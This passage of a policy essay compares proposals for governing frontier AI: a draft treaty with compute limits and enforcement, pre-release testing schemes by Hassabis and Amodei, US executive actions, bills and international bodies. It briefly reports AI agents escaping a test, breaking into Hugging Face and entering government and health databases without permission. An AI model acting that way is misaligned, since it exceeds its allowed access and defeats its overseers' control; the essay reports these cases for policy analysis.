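- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must report the run beforehand, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a new model, apart from exceptions that the technical body could allow for things like medical technology or self-driving cars.
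- Further training of a model that already exists may not exceed 10²³.

These limits are below the frontier of 2025, and further below that of 2026. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one with that much computation. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation it took, but nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it.

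A limit on operations would be hard to enforce without control of the chips. The draft requires owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, which a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach in less than three hours. A small unmonitored cluster would therefore be of little use for cheating. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and members would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement.

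The ban on research is the most contentious part. It covers research on better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but think a limit on compute would fail without such restrictions.

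By one estimate, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 243, and a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹. That is below the level at which anyone has to report a run, and sixteen H100s could do it in three days. Finke (2026) likewise notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a compute limit below what developers normally use does not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms still improve the models. A fixed limit slows progress, but to keep capability from rising, governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research as well.

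Enforcement would start with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, any member with credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, such as sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips or bombing data centres. Members could do this even to a country that had not signed. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and could still be attacked if it then resumed the work.

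Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for these measures does not exist, and sketch a path in six stages. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, research on verification and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials, share confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems and give advance notice of large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate the limits and test the inspections. The treaty would take effect only in the fourth stage, and the last two would be for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence carefully.

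People who want to stop and people who only want to prepare could therefore work together for some time. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of the second-stage measures. But a halt that begins in the fourth stage would not stop development now, and if the last safe moment is as near as Scher and colleagues fear, it might pass during the earlier stages.

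One of the draft's assumptions is also weaker now than when it was written. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research, so inspectors needed to watch mainly for training. By April 2026, Anthropic's agents were designing and running their own safety experiments. If today's models can also find better training methods, governments would have to monitor how people use them, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive and perhaps impossible. This supports their claim that waiting makes a halt harder, but it also means their draft may no longer be strict enough.

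### When would it end?

Critics worry that a halt of this kind would become permanent. The Statement on Superintelligence gives them some reason to worry, because it doesn't specify how broad a scientific consensus must be or who decides that it exists. Some advocates would not object to a permanent halt, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute has proposed never developing AI above certain levels.

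Scher and colleagues want the halt to end eventually, but only after a long time. Their conditions for ending it might include an alignment research field with several years of success, expert agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. They think a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk but still not be enough. A treaty that permits a long halt also lets governments decide later to shorten it.

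Finke studied this question in more detail and found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed specifies what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to lapse. They mainly contain rules for how a dissatisfied country can leave. He therefore compares several conditions for raising a compute limit by how accurately each tracks the danger and how easily governments could tell that it had been met.

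| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to surge ahead on that date |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | A good record under the limit may not predict safety without it, and someone could cause an incident to prolong the halt |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | It needs perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and could grow powerful compared with any one state |
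| Progress in safety research and society's preparations | High | Medium | Experts do not agree on how much is enough |

The last of these conditions is the most relevant and the hardest to write down. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have raised the limit too soon.

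Finke proposes starting the halt before settling how it ends. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far.

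The two plans differ most in what happens when governments disagree. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States or China could veto any relaxation, so either could keep the halt in place for decades. Under Finke's plan, a single government could end the halt by refusing to extend it. That largely addresses the fear that the halt would become permanent, but if alignment takes ten years to solve, the halt would end too early, and perhaps abruptly if unused computing power had built up in the meantime.

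The history of arms control treaties suggests that early collapse is the more likely failure. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty, and North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No country has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had violated it.

### Force and state power

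A treaty that permits air strikes on data centres could start a war of the kind arms control should prevent. Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force in this way without a treaty permitting it, as Israel and the United States did when they struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that explicit rules would make force a better deterrent and harder to abuse. Their draft treaty allows force only as a last resort, requires a public statement of the target and the conditions for stopping, and forbids using force to take territory or change a regime.

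The rules may restrain a strong country that attacks a weak one, but they are much less convincing between the United States and China. A member could act on its own reading of the evidence, and the Council would review the attack only afterwards. Under the draft, other members should not treat a proper Protective Action as an act of aggression, but it is hard to imagine either government accepting a strike on its own soil. Between nuclear powers, the agreement would depend mainly on both wanting to keep it. Finke assumes this too, and expects countries to comply mainly to avoid damage to their reputations.

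The other worry is what governments would do with so much control at home. They would track AI researchers, punish prohibited work, and stop people from publishing or even teaching it. Scher and colleagues point to precedents in the United States, where the law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946. They admit that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional for information that private citizens produce.

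Their main reply is that continuing development is worse for freedom. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, and little would stop them from keeping that power permanently. This argument is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. A reader who thinks it is decades away, or impossible, would be accepting definite restrictions on research to avoid a concentration of power that may never come. The draft limits the intrusion in some ways. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and very few private individuals own enough to need a monitored facility. But the ban on research has no such threshold, so it would apply to students as well as to companies with data centres.

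## The case for testing every frontier model before release

Many people who would not ban research still want someone other than the developer to examine each frontier model before its public release. Their proposals would not restrict training. The United States could require such an examination in its own market without a treaty, and the requirement would also cover Chinese models offered to American customers.

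The reasoning resembles that behind drug approval and aircraft certification. A developer knows its model best, but it also makes more money by releasing it before rivals release theirs. Hassabis argues that this race advances the frontier faster than people come to understand the technology, and that such high stakes and deep uncertainty call for caution.

By the time he published his proposal in July 2026, the companies also had a commercial reason to want organised tests with known rules, since they could face government review anyway. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreign users' access to them, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic temporarily disabled both models. It then negotiated for two and a half weeks without established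 rules, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted. Both companies thought the government's demands were excessive for the safety problems officials had found, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

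### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis wants the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI. His plan has five steps:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and sets thresholds on them. A model that meets the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class".
2. The developer gives the body its model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on anything that touches national security.
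4. After release, the developer and the body work together on any critical vulnerabilities that turn up.
5. Once the tests have proved effective and robust, they stop being voluntary. A frontier model then has to pass before anyone can deploy it in the US market.

The definition in the first step is based on what a model can do, whereas Scher and colleagues' draft treaty uses the amount of computation used in training. A benchmark threshold does not become looser as training methods improve, but a developer learns its model's scores only after training, so this definition cannot trigger a check before then.

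Which models are tested also depends on how the body updates the thresholds. If they rise along with the best models, a company that is a year behind will be exempt, even though its model has the capabilities that alarmed officials a year earlier. Hassabis told Axios that today's cyber capabilities, and far graver biological and nuclear threats, could be present in open-source models within 18 months. To catch those models, the body would need some thresholds that stay fixed at a dangerous level of ability.

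The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk subjects. For agents, the body would also look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety restrictions. It would also check for good practice, such as whether a model watermarks the images it generates and produces reasoning that people can read. Hassabis proposes updating the tests about every quarter at first. The companies would help write the early tests, but the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. Researchers disagree about how much such tests can find.

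The 30 days in Hassabis's proposal are a maximum, so a company could hand over its model a week before launch and still comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes them as a minimum, which would be a much stricter rule.

Most of the money would come from the industry. Hassabis thinks the body would need a substantial budget, because it would use a great deal of computing power and compete with the companies for staff. He told Axios that most board members should be independent. He would like the board to include winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, as well as people from industry, government and the open-source community. He wanted the body to be running before the end of 2026.

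A company with a frontier-class model would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage it to publish technical details of its models, keep its systems secure, vet key employees and fund enough safety research. Hassabis expects companies to want the label for its prestige. Models below the threshold, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Hassabis says the body could coordinate a slowdown "if deemed necessary", but he does not specify who would decide, on what evidence, or how much the companies would have to slow down. One advantage of this arrangement is that federal supervision might protect the companies from antitrust claims. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, and the lawsuit of September 2026 accuses four of them of having done so. In 1975 the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the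 New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because a federal agency had the power to supervise them. An AI body would probably need Congress to create similar powers first.

The proposal won praise from people who rarely agree. Kahn lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman and Elon Musk among those who welcomed it. Even David Sacks, who usually opposes anything like a licence for AI, thought it had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones. Hassabis gives no date for making the tests mandatory and does not say who would decide when they are good enough. If a body funded by the companies made that decision, the companies would have little reason to hurry it.

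### FINRA and the limits of the comparison

Hassabis bases his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, regulates the securities markets and leaves much of the daily supervision of brokers to FINRA. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines them, and can fine them or expel them from the business. The SEC approves the rules, inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the industry, but its authority comes from the government.

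Hassabis's body would lack that authority during its voluntary phase. An AI company could leave the standards body and keep releasing models, whereas a broker who leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate work to a self-regulatory organisation and supervise it. An AI body would therefore have to sit under the SEC, a financial regulator, or wait for a new law.

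FINRA's record is mixed. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, has complained that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits. FINRA can warn investors about a high-risk firm by labelling it "restricted". In the first year it labelled no firms, but SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

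Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think a body like FINRA could work, but identify several ways in which AI is harder to oversee than securities brokers. Nguyen and Tabassi were formerly the leading AI officials at the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, respectively.

One difficulty is secrecy. FINRA's inspections of brokers have never produced findings that themselves mattered to national security, but a body that tests frontier models will quickly learn how to use them for serious attacks. It will also have access to every leading company's unreleased models, so foreign spies will try hard to get in. Dangerous capabilities may go unexamined if the body shares too little with the government, but if it works too closely with the security agencies, it may turn into an intelligence service without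 the usual protections.

Evaluators also have limited access. Companies currently decide which outsiders may test a model, usually under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time, and evaluators can examine only what the company chooses to show. There is no settled science of testing frontier models, whereas FINRA's examiners can check a broker's accounts against settled rules. Developers keep changing a model after release, so a certificate may soon no longer apply to the version in use.

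A regulator funded by its members also depends less on each one when it has many. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms and can expel one with little loss of income. If five companies paid equal shares for an AI body, any of them could cut its budget by a fifth by leaving, and the staff would know that when they wrote their reports.

### Amodei's alternative

Dario Amodei published his plan, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, about a month before Hassabis published his. Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes and wants them regulated much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a new design meets the FAA's safety standards before airlines can fly it, and the agency can later ground every aircraft of that type. Amodei wants the government to have similar powers to block or reverse a model's release.

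| | Hassabis | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that score above thresholds on benchmarks | Those above a threshold of training compute |
| Subjects of the tests | Cybersecurity, biological threats, other high-risk domains, deception and evasion of safeguards | Cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three |
| Tester | An industry-funded body, with help from federal agencies | A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects |
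| If a model fails | No legal consequence at first, and later no access to the US market | The government can block or reverse deployment from the start |

Amodei did not yet want this in 2023 and 2024. He thought nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so early rules would probably add paperwork and miss the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, and helped pass them in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei believes Mythos's skill at finding security flaws has since made the danger clear in cybersecurity, and that biological risks may soon become clear too.

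Amodei's list of tests includes automated AI research, which Hassabis does not name as something to test. Testing for it comes closer to addressing what the signatories of the July staff letter feared, but Amodei's remedy still applies only at deployment. A company whose model failed the test could keep it off the market and still use it to build the next one.

Amodei is also more worried about how a government might misuse the tests. He would let it block models only over the four subjects, and he would add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though he did not specify what these should be. Anthropic, his own company, had already fought the Pentagon over military uses of its models. It faced the danger he described a day after he published the essay, when the Commerce Department restricted two of its models.

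The same essay contains a good argument against Amodei's plan. He compares AI to drugs, cars and aeroplanes, but later complains that a new drug takes seven or eight years to get through the regulators, partly because they assume that most candidates do not work. A comparable delay would amount to a ban on frontier models. Amodei answers that he fears excessive caution mainly in the fields that AI will speed up, such as medicine, and insufficient caution in AI itself. That distinction is reasonable, but it does not explain how to keep an AI regulator from becoming as slow as the drug regulators he criticises.

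Amodei's plan differs sharply from OpenAI's June proposal, in which the evaluator cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute also points out that most of what OpenAI's scheme needs, including the risk thresholds and the institutions to assess them, does not yet exist, and that policymakers would have to do much of the work.

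### What the White House did

Donald Trump's administration wanted something looser than any of these. In June 2026 he signed an executive order that asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them to the public. The order gave officials until August 1 to write a voluntary framework for the reviews. They met the deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. An official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was ready but declined to describe it.

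Only a selected group of technology companies saw the administration's AI review framework. The administration generally left out smaller companies and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework.

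Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal reported in July that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. The plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms that feared cyberattacks and AI companies that disliked unpredictable government orders. Nobody had settled how to fund the regulator, which tests it would use, or what the SEC would do about companies whose shares do not trade publicly, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

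The politics shifted within days. On July 17 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivals more expensive American ones, and AI shares fell. Sacks blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly through demands for government approval of models. Officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

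The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, was the most obvious federal candidate for the work, but it was also in trouble. The administration had replaced its original choice of director, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Kahn reports that many people believed CAISI had lost influence in a struggle between agencies over which should lead on AI.

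### The companies' own body and the September accord

The companies had wanted a standards body under federal oversight, but when the executive order stalled, they began planning one without that oversight. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

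Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan (2026) reports these details in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* and adds that the companies have not set out any enforcement powers.

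The Authority would therefore copy FINRA's funding and much of its work, but the SEC would not oversee it. Common standards could still be useful. If three companies tested for the same things in the same way, outsiders could compare their results, and a future law could adopt the standards. But if a founding company disliked a result, it seems only bad publicity would stop it from releasing the model. Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised self-regulation in the days around the announcement.

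The White House accord of September 29 has a similar weakness. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) reported that it carries no penalties and does not require the companies to publish their audit results. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the companies' commitment as a step towards self-regulation but said that questions remained open.

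AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) describes a firmer measure. According to the article, the administration began requiring AI companies to report and fix security incidents on October 9, after an Anthropic model entered government networks without permission. The administration did not specify any penalties. AiSeek is an online news digest and a weak source for such a large change. Even if the article is right, the requirement applies only after a security incident, so it does not require companies to test models before release.

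The accord became somewhat more concrete in the autumn. A White House task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). By December 31 each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, though there is still no penalty for missing a deadline.

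By the remaining deadlines on January 31, 2027, each company has to write standards for its internal controls and set up an independent committee to review whether it is keeping the accord. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), says that nobody has yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, so an auditor who starts work on January 1 may first have to find out what to audit. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to admit outside evaluators, so they also have to do little that is new to meet the December deadline.

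### The bills in Congress

Advocacy groups wanted Congress to replace these voluntary arrangements. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with groups as different as Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. They argued that the government must set binding safety standards because companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust. They also asked for compulsory independent audits, and for tests both before a company uses a model internally and before it releases one. They wanted federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

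Congress was moving slowly on AI legislation. By September 17, House committees had approved 11 AI bills since the start of the summer, but the full House had voted on none of them, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that had been made by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

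The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and least prescriptive. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original version on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors. It would have required audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also have set uniform national standards to avoid rules that vary by state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

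Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration rejects licensing, but their description fits its treatment of Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6. MONITOR and FRONTIER would both leave the testing to independent organisations.

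The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI could also require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

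SAFE is therefore the only one of the three bills that directly addresses pacing. Its internal tests would also cover more than the tests Hassabis and Amodei propose, which start at release. They might have covered OpenAI's prototype in July, but only if the law counted an evaluation inside the company as internal deployment. The prototype escaped during a test, so the evaluators would need a say in how a company runs its tests, as well as in what it does with the results.

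The bill's main weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months. If that continued, models could complete tasks about 23 times as long by the end of those 18 months.

Maloy is so far the only Republican to back any of the three bills. Bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, though Trump can still veto any bill they pass.

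### Capture, secrecy and penalties

When critics of these schemes warn of "regulatory capture", they mean either that a body the companies fund may be too lenient with them, or that it may write rules only the largest companies can afford to follow.

Credit-rating agencies are a clear precedent for lenient evaluators. A company that issues a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it, and the 2008 financial crisis badly damaged trust in those ratings. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would therefore separate three jobs that the proposals tend to combine. The people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean would take only neutral money from outside the industry. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through an engineering group such as MLCommons. Evaluation would have its own structure and finances.

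This seems better than relying on an independent majority on the board, as Hassabis does. FINRA already gives its public governors a majority, and the Council on Foreign Relations piece notes a continuing worry that public members' own conflicts of interest can gradually change the board's priorities. The division of labour doesn't settle who chooses the evaluator. Amodei's private evaluators would have the same problem as credit rating agencies if a developer could pick the one it expected to be most lenient. The government could prevent that by assigning evaluators to models. The US Senate voted for a similar scheme for credit ratings in 2010, but Congress dropped it from the final law.

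Government testing avoids this conflict of interest but creates a political one. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. Recent events support him, since an administration that rejects a director of CAISI because of a former employer could also treat that employer's models differently from its rivals'. Industry can also influence agencies. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

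The worry about smaller companies is strongest when the rules are secret. A start-up cannot prepare for a review whose criteria only its larger competitors have read. Keeping the test questions confidential makes sense, since developers could train models on them and criminals could learn from them. Those reasons do not apply to the thresholds, the deadlines or the appeals procedure, and the White House could publish them now.

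Open rules would reduce the disadvantage but not eliminate it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification requires, as Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* points out. Hassabis's exemption protects most start-ups while they stay behind the frontier, and a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford a month of tests. The burden is heavier for a small team that cheaply improves an open-weight model until it crosses the threshold, because the review might cost more than the work did.

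Bennett's complaint about FINRA suggests that a fine changes little if a company gains more by breaking the rule. Neither the accord nor, so far, the Standards Authority provides for even a fine. Losing access to the American market would cost a developer far more. That is why Hassabis's final step, which would refuse such access, matters much more than his first four, and why Bengio wants a timetable for it.

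The Council on Foreign Relations paper predicts that skilled testers will be the scarcest resource for whichever body does the testing, because most of them now work for private companies. A government evaluator under the SAFE AI Act would often have to judge the work of former colleagues, and Karpf's worry about evaluators whom a company could hire away would also apply. Congress could require a waiting period before evaluators join a company whose models they have tested, as it does for some bank examiners, but that would make the jobs harder to fill.

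## The case for an international oversight body, and the institutions it would copy

A national regulator can test the models that companies build or sell on its territory. Supporters of an international body argue that this leaves gaps, because a model can be trained in one country, run in a second, and used by a criminal in a third to do damage in a fourth. The fourth country's government may never have had a chance to examine the model.

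At least one accident in 2026 crossed borders in this way. On September 23, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). An American law on how companies test their agents might have prevented this, but Australians have no say in American laws.

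Open-weight models make national rules even easier to get around. If twenty governments require tests before release and one does not, a developer in that country can publish weights that anybody in the other twenty can download. The effect of the rules then depends much more on the most lenient regulator than on the average one.

Governments outside the United States also worry about losing access to frontier models. After the Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, allied countries knew that the US government could cut them off without consulting them, and they would like some say in such decisions.

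The argument is weaker where countries can act alone. A government with a large market can influence foreign developers by itself, since a company that wants European customers has to follow European law. Hospitals and banks can fix their security flaws wherever the attacks come from. An international body would help most with dangers that a country can neither stop at its border nor reverse afterwards, such as a pathogen designed with AI's help or a model that escapes its developer's control.

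### Which institutions could it copy?

Advocates disagree about what the body should do. Modest proposals would have it assess the science and set standards, while more ambitious ones would have it inspect data centres or order a slowdown. Existing institutions do most of these things in other fields, though their powers vary widely.

| Function | Closest existing institution | Who pays | What happens if a state refuses |
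|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Governments, voluntarily | Nothing |
| Set standards | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Member states, in fixed shares | Other states can stop accepting its certificates |
| Test models | The network of national AI institutes | Each government funds its own institute | Nothing |
| Inspect | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Member states, mostly in fixed shares | The agency's board reports it to the UN Security Council |
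| Review whether states enforce the rules | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Its members | It goes on a public list, and foreign banks become wary |
| Order a slowdown | UN Security Council | UN members, in fixed shares | Sanctions or force, unless a permanent member vetoes them |

The IPCC is the easiest to copy. Volunteer scientists review existing research rather than doing their own, and governments then approve the summary line by line. That approval makes it hard for a government to dispute the findings later. But a full cycle of reports takes five to seven years, which is far too slow for AI.

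The United Nations already has a panel of this kind for AI. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, with 40 members who serve as individuals, and asked it for a report every year. The panel can also publish much faster than that. In September it released a brief on AI agents that described in detail how OpenAI's agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, only two months after the break-in became public. But unlike climate scientists, who can take their own measurements, the panel depends on companies for much of the evidence about frontier models, and it has no power to demand more than they disclose.

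The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a better model for standards. Two thirds of its 36-member Council can adopt a standard for aircraft or pilots, and each of the 193 member states then has to follow it or report how its own rules differ. ICAO audits how well states supervise their airlines, but it cannot ground an aircraft, so penalties come from other states. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, checks whether foreign authorities meet ICAO's standards. If a country fails, its airlines cannot open new routes to the United States. Mexico failed in 2021 and took more than two years to pass again.

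The arrangement also protects countries from a mistake by the manufacturer's own regulator. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 11, 2019, two days before the FAA did. Most countries could do the same with a model that runs on the developer's servers, by ordering the developer to block local users. That wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because users can run copies on their own hardware. Aviation authorities also agree on what makes an aircraft airworthy, and there is no equivalent standard for frontier models yet.

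None of the institutions usually cited as examples tests products itself. National AI institutes come closest. According to a UK government press release, countries agreed to link them in a network in May 2024, six months after Britain launched the first one. Members of the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, have run the same tests on the same models to see whether they get the same results. They found that small differences in how testers set up a model can change its score. Without this work, Canada would have little reason to trust a certificate from Singapore. The network can't require a company to hand over a model, and China was not a founding member.

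### Inspectors and blacklists

Altman and many others cite the IAEA because it has inspectors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let the agency check it. If the agency's 35-member board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports the country to the Security Council.

The system has worked well with most countries, but not with those most determined to resist it. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors within weeks.

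Two features of nuclear inspection would transfer poorly to AI. First, nuclear inspectors measure a scarce physical material. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, but no fixed amount of compute makes a model dangerous. Second, the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require inspections in the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, and they open only some civilian sites to inspectors. An AI agency that exempted the countries already at the frontier would exempt the United States and China, leaving little frontier development to inspect.

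The IAEA also took a long time to become the agency people now want to copy. Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 and it opened in 1957, but the treaty that gave it most of its inspection work did not take effect until 1970.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no treaty and no inspectors, but states fear it. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, created it in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. Experts from other countries review whether a government has the required laws and whether they work. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" and the worst on a blacklist, currently North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cuts the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. This happens without a court order, because foreign banks become more careful about doing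 business there.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) therefore recommends FATF as a model for AI, along with the Basel Committee, which sets bank capital rules that national regulators enforce. Chip makers, cloud companies and countries with large markets would take the place of the cautious banks, avoiding any country that lets its developers release untested models. This could work well against a small country that tried to attract AI companies with lax rules. It would be weaker against China, which trains its own frontier models and has a huge home market. It would hardly work against the United States, because American companies make or design most of what the other members would have to withhold.

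### Who could order a slowdown?

An oversight body could also call governments together when a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. The World Health Organization does something similar for epidemics. After consulting experts, its director-general can declare an international emergency and recommend responses, which governments can ignore. For AI, someone would first have to define the thresholds. In May 2024, 27 nations and the European Union agreed to develop shared ones, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. More than two years later, governments have no common threshold at which a model would be too dangerous to release.

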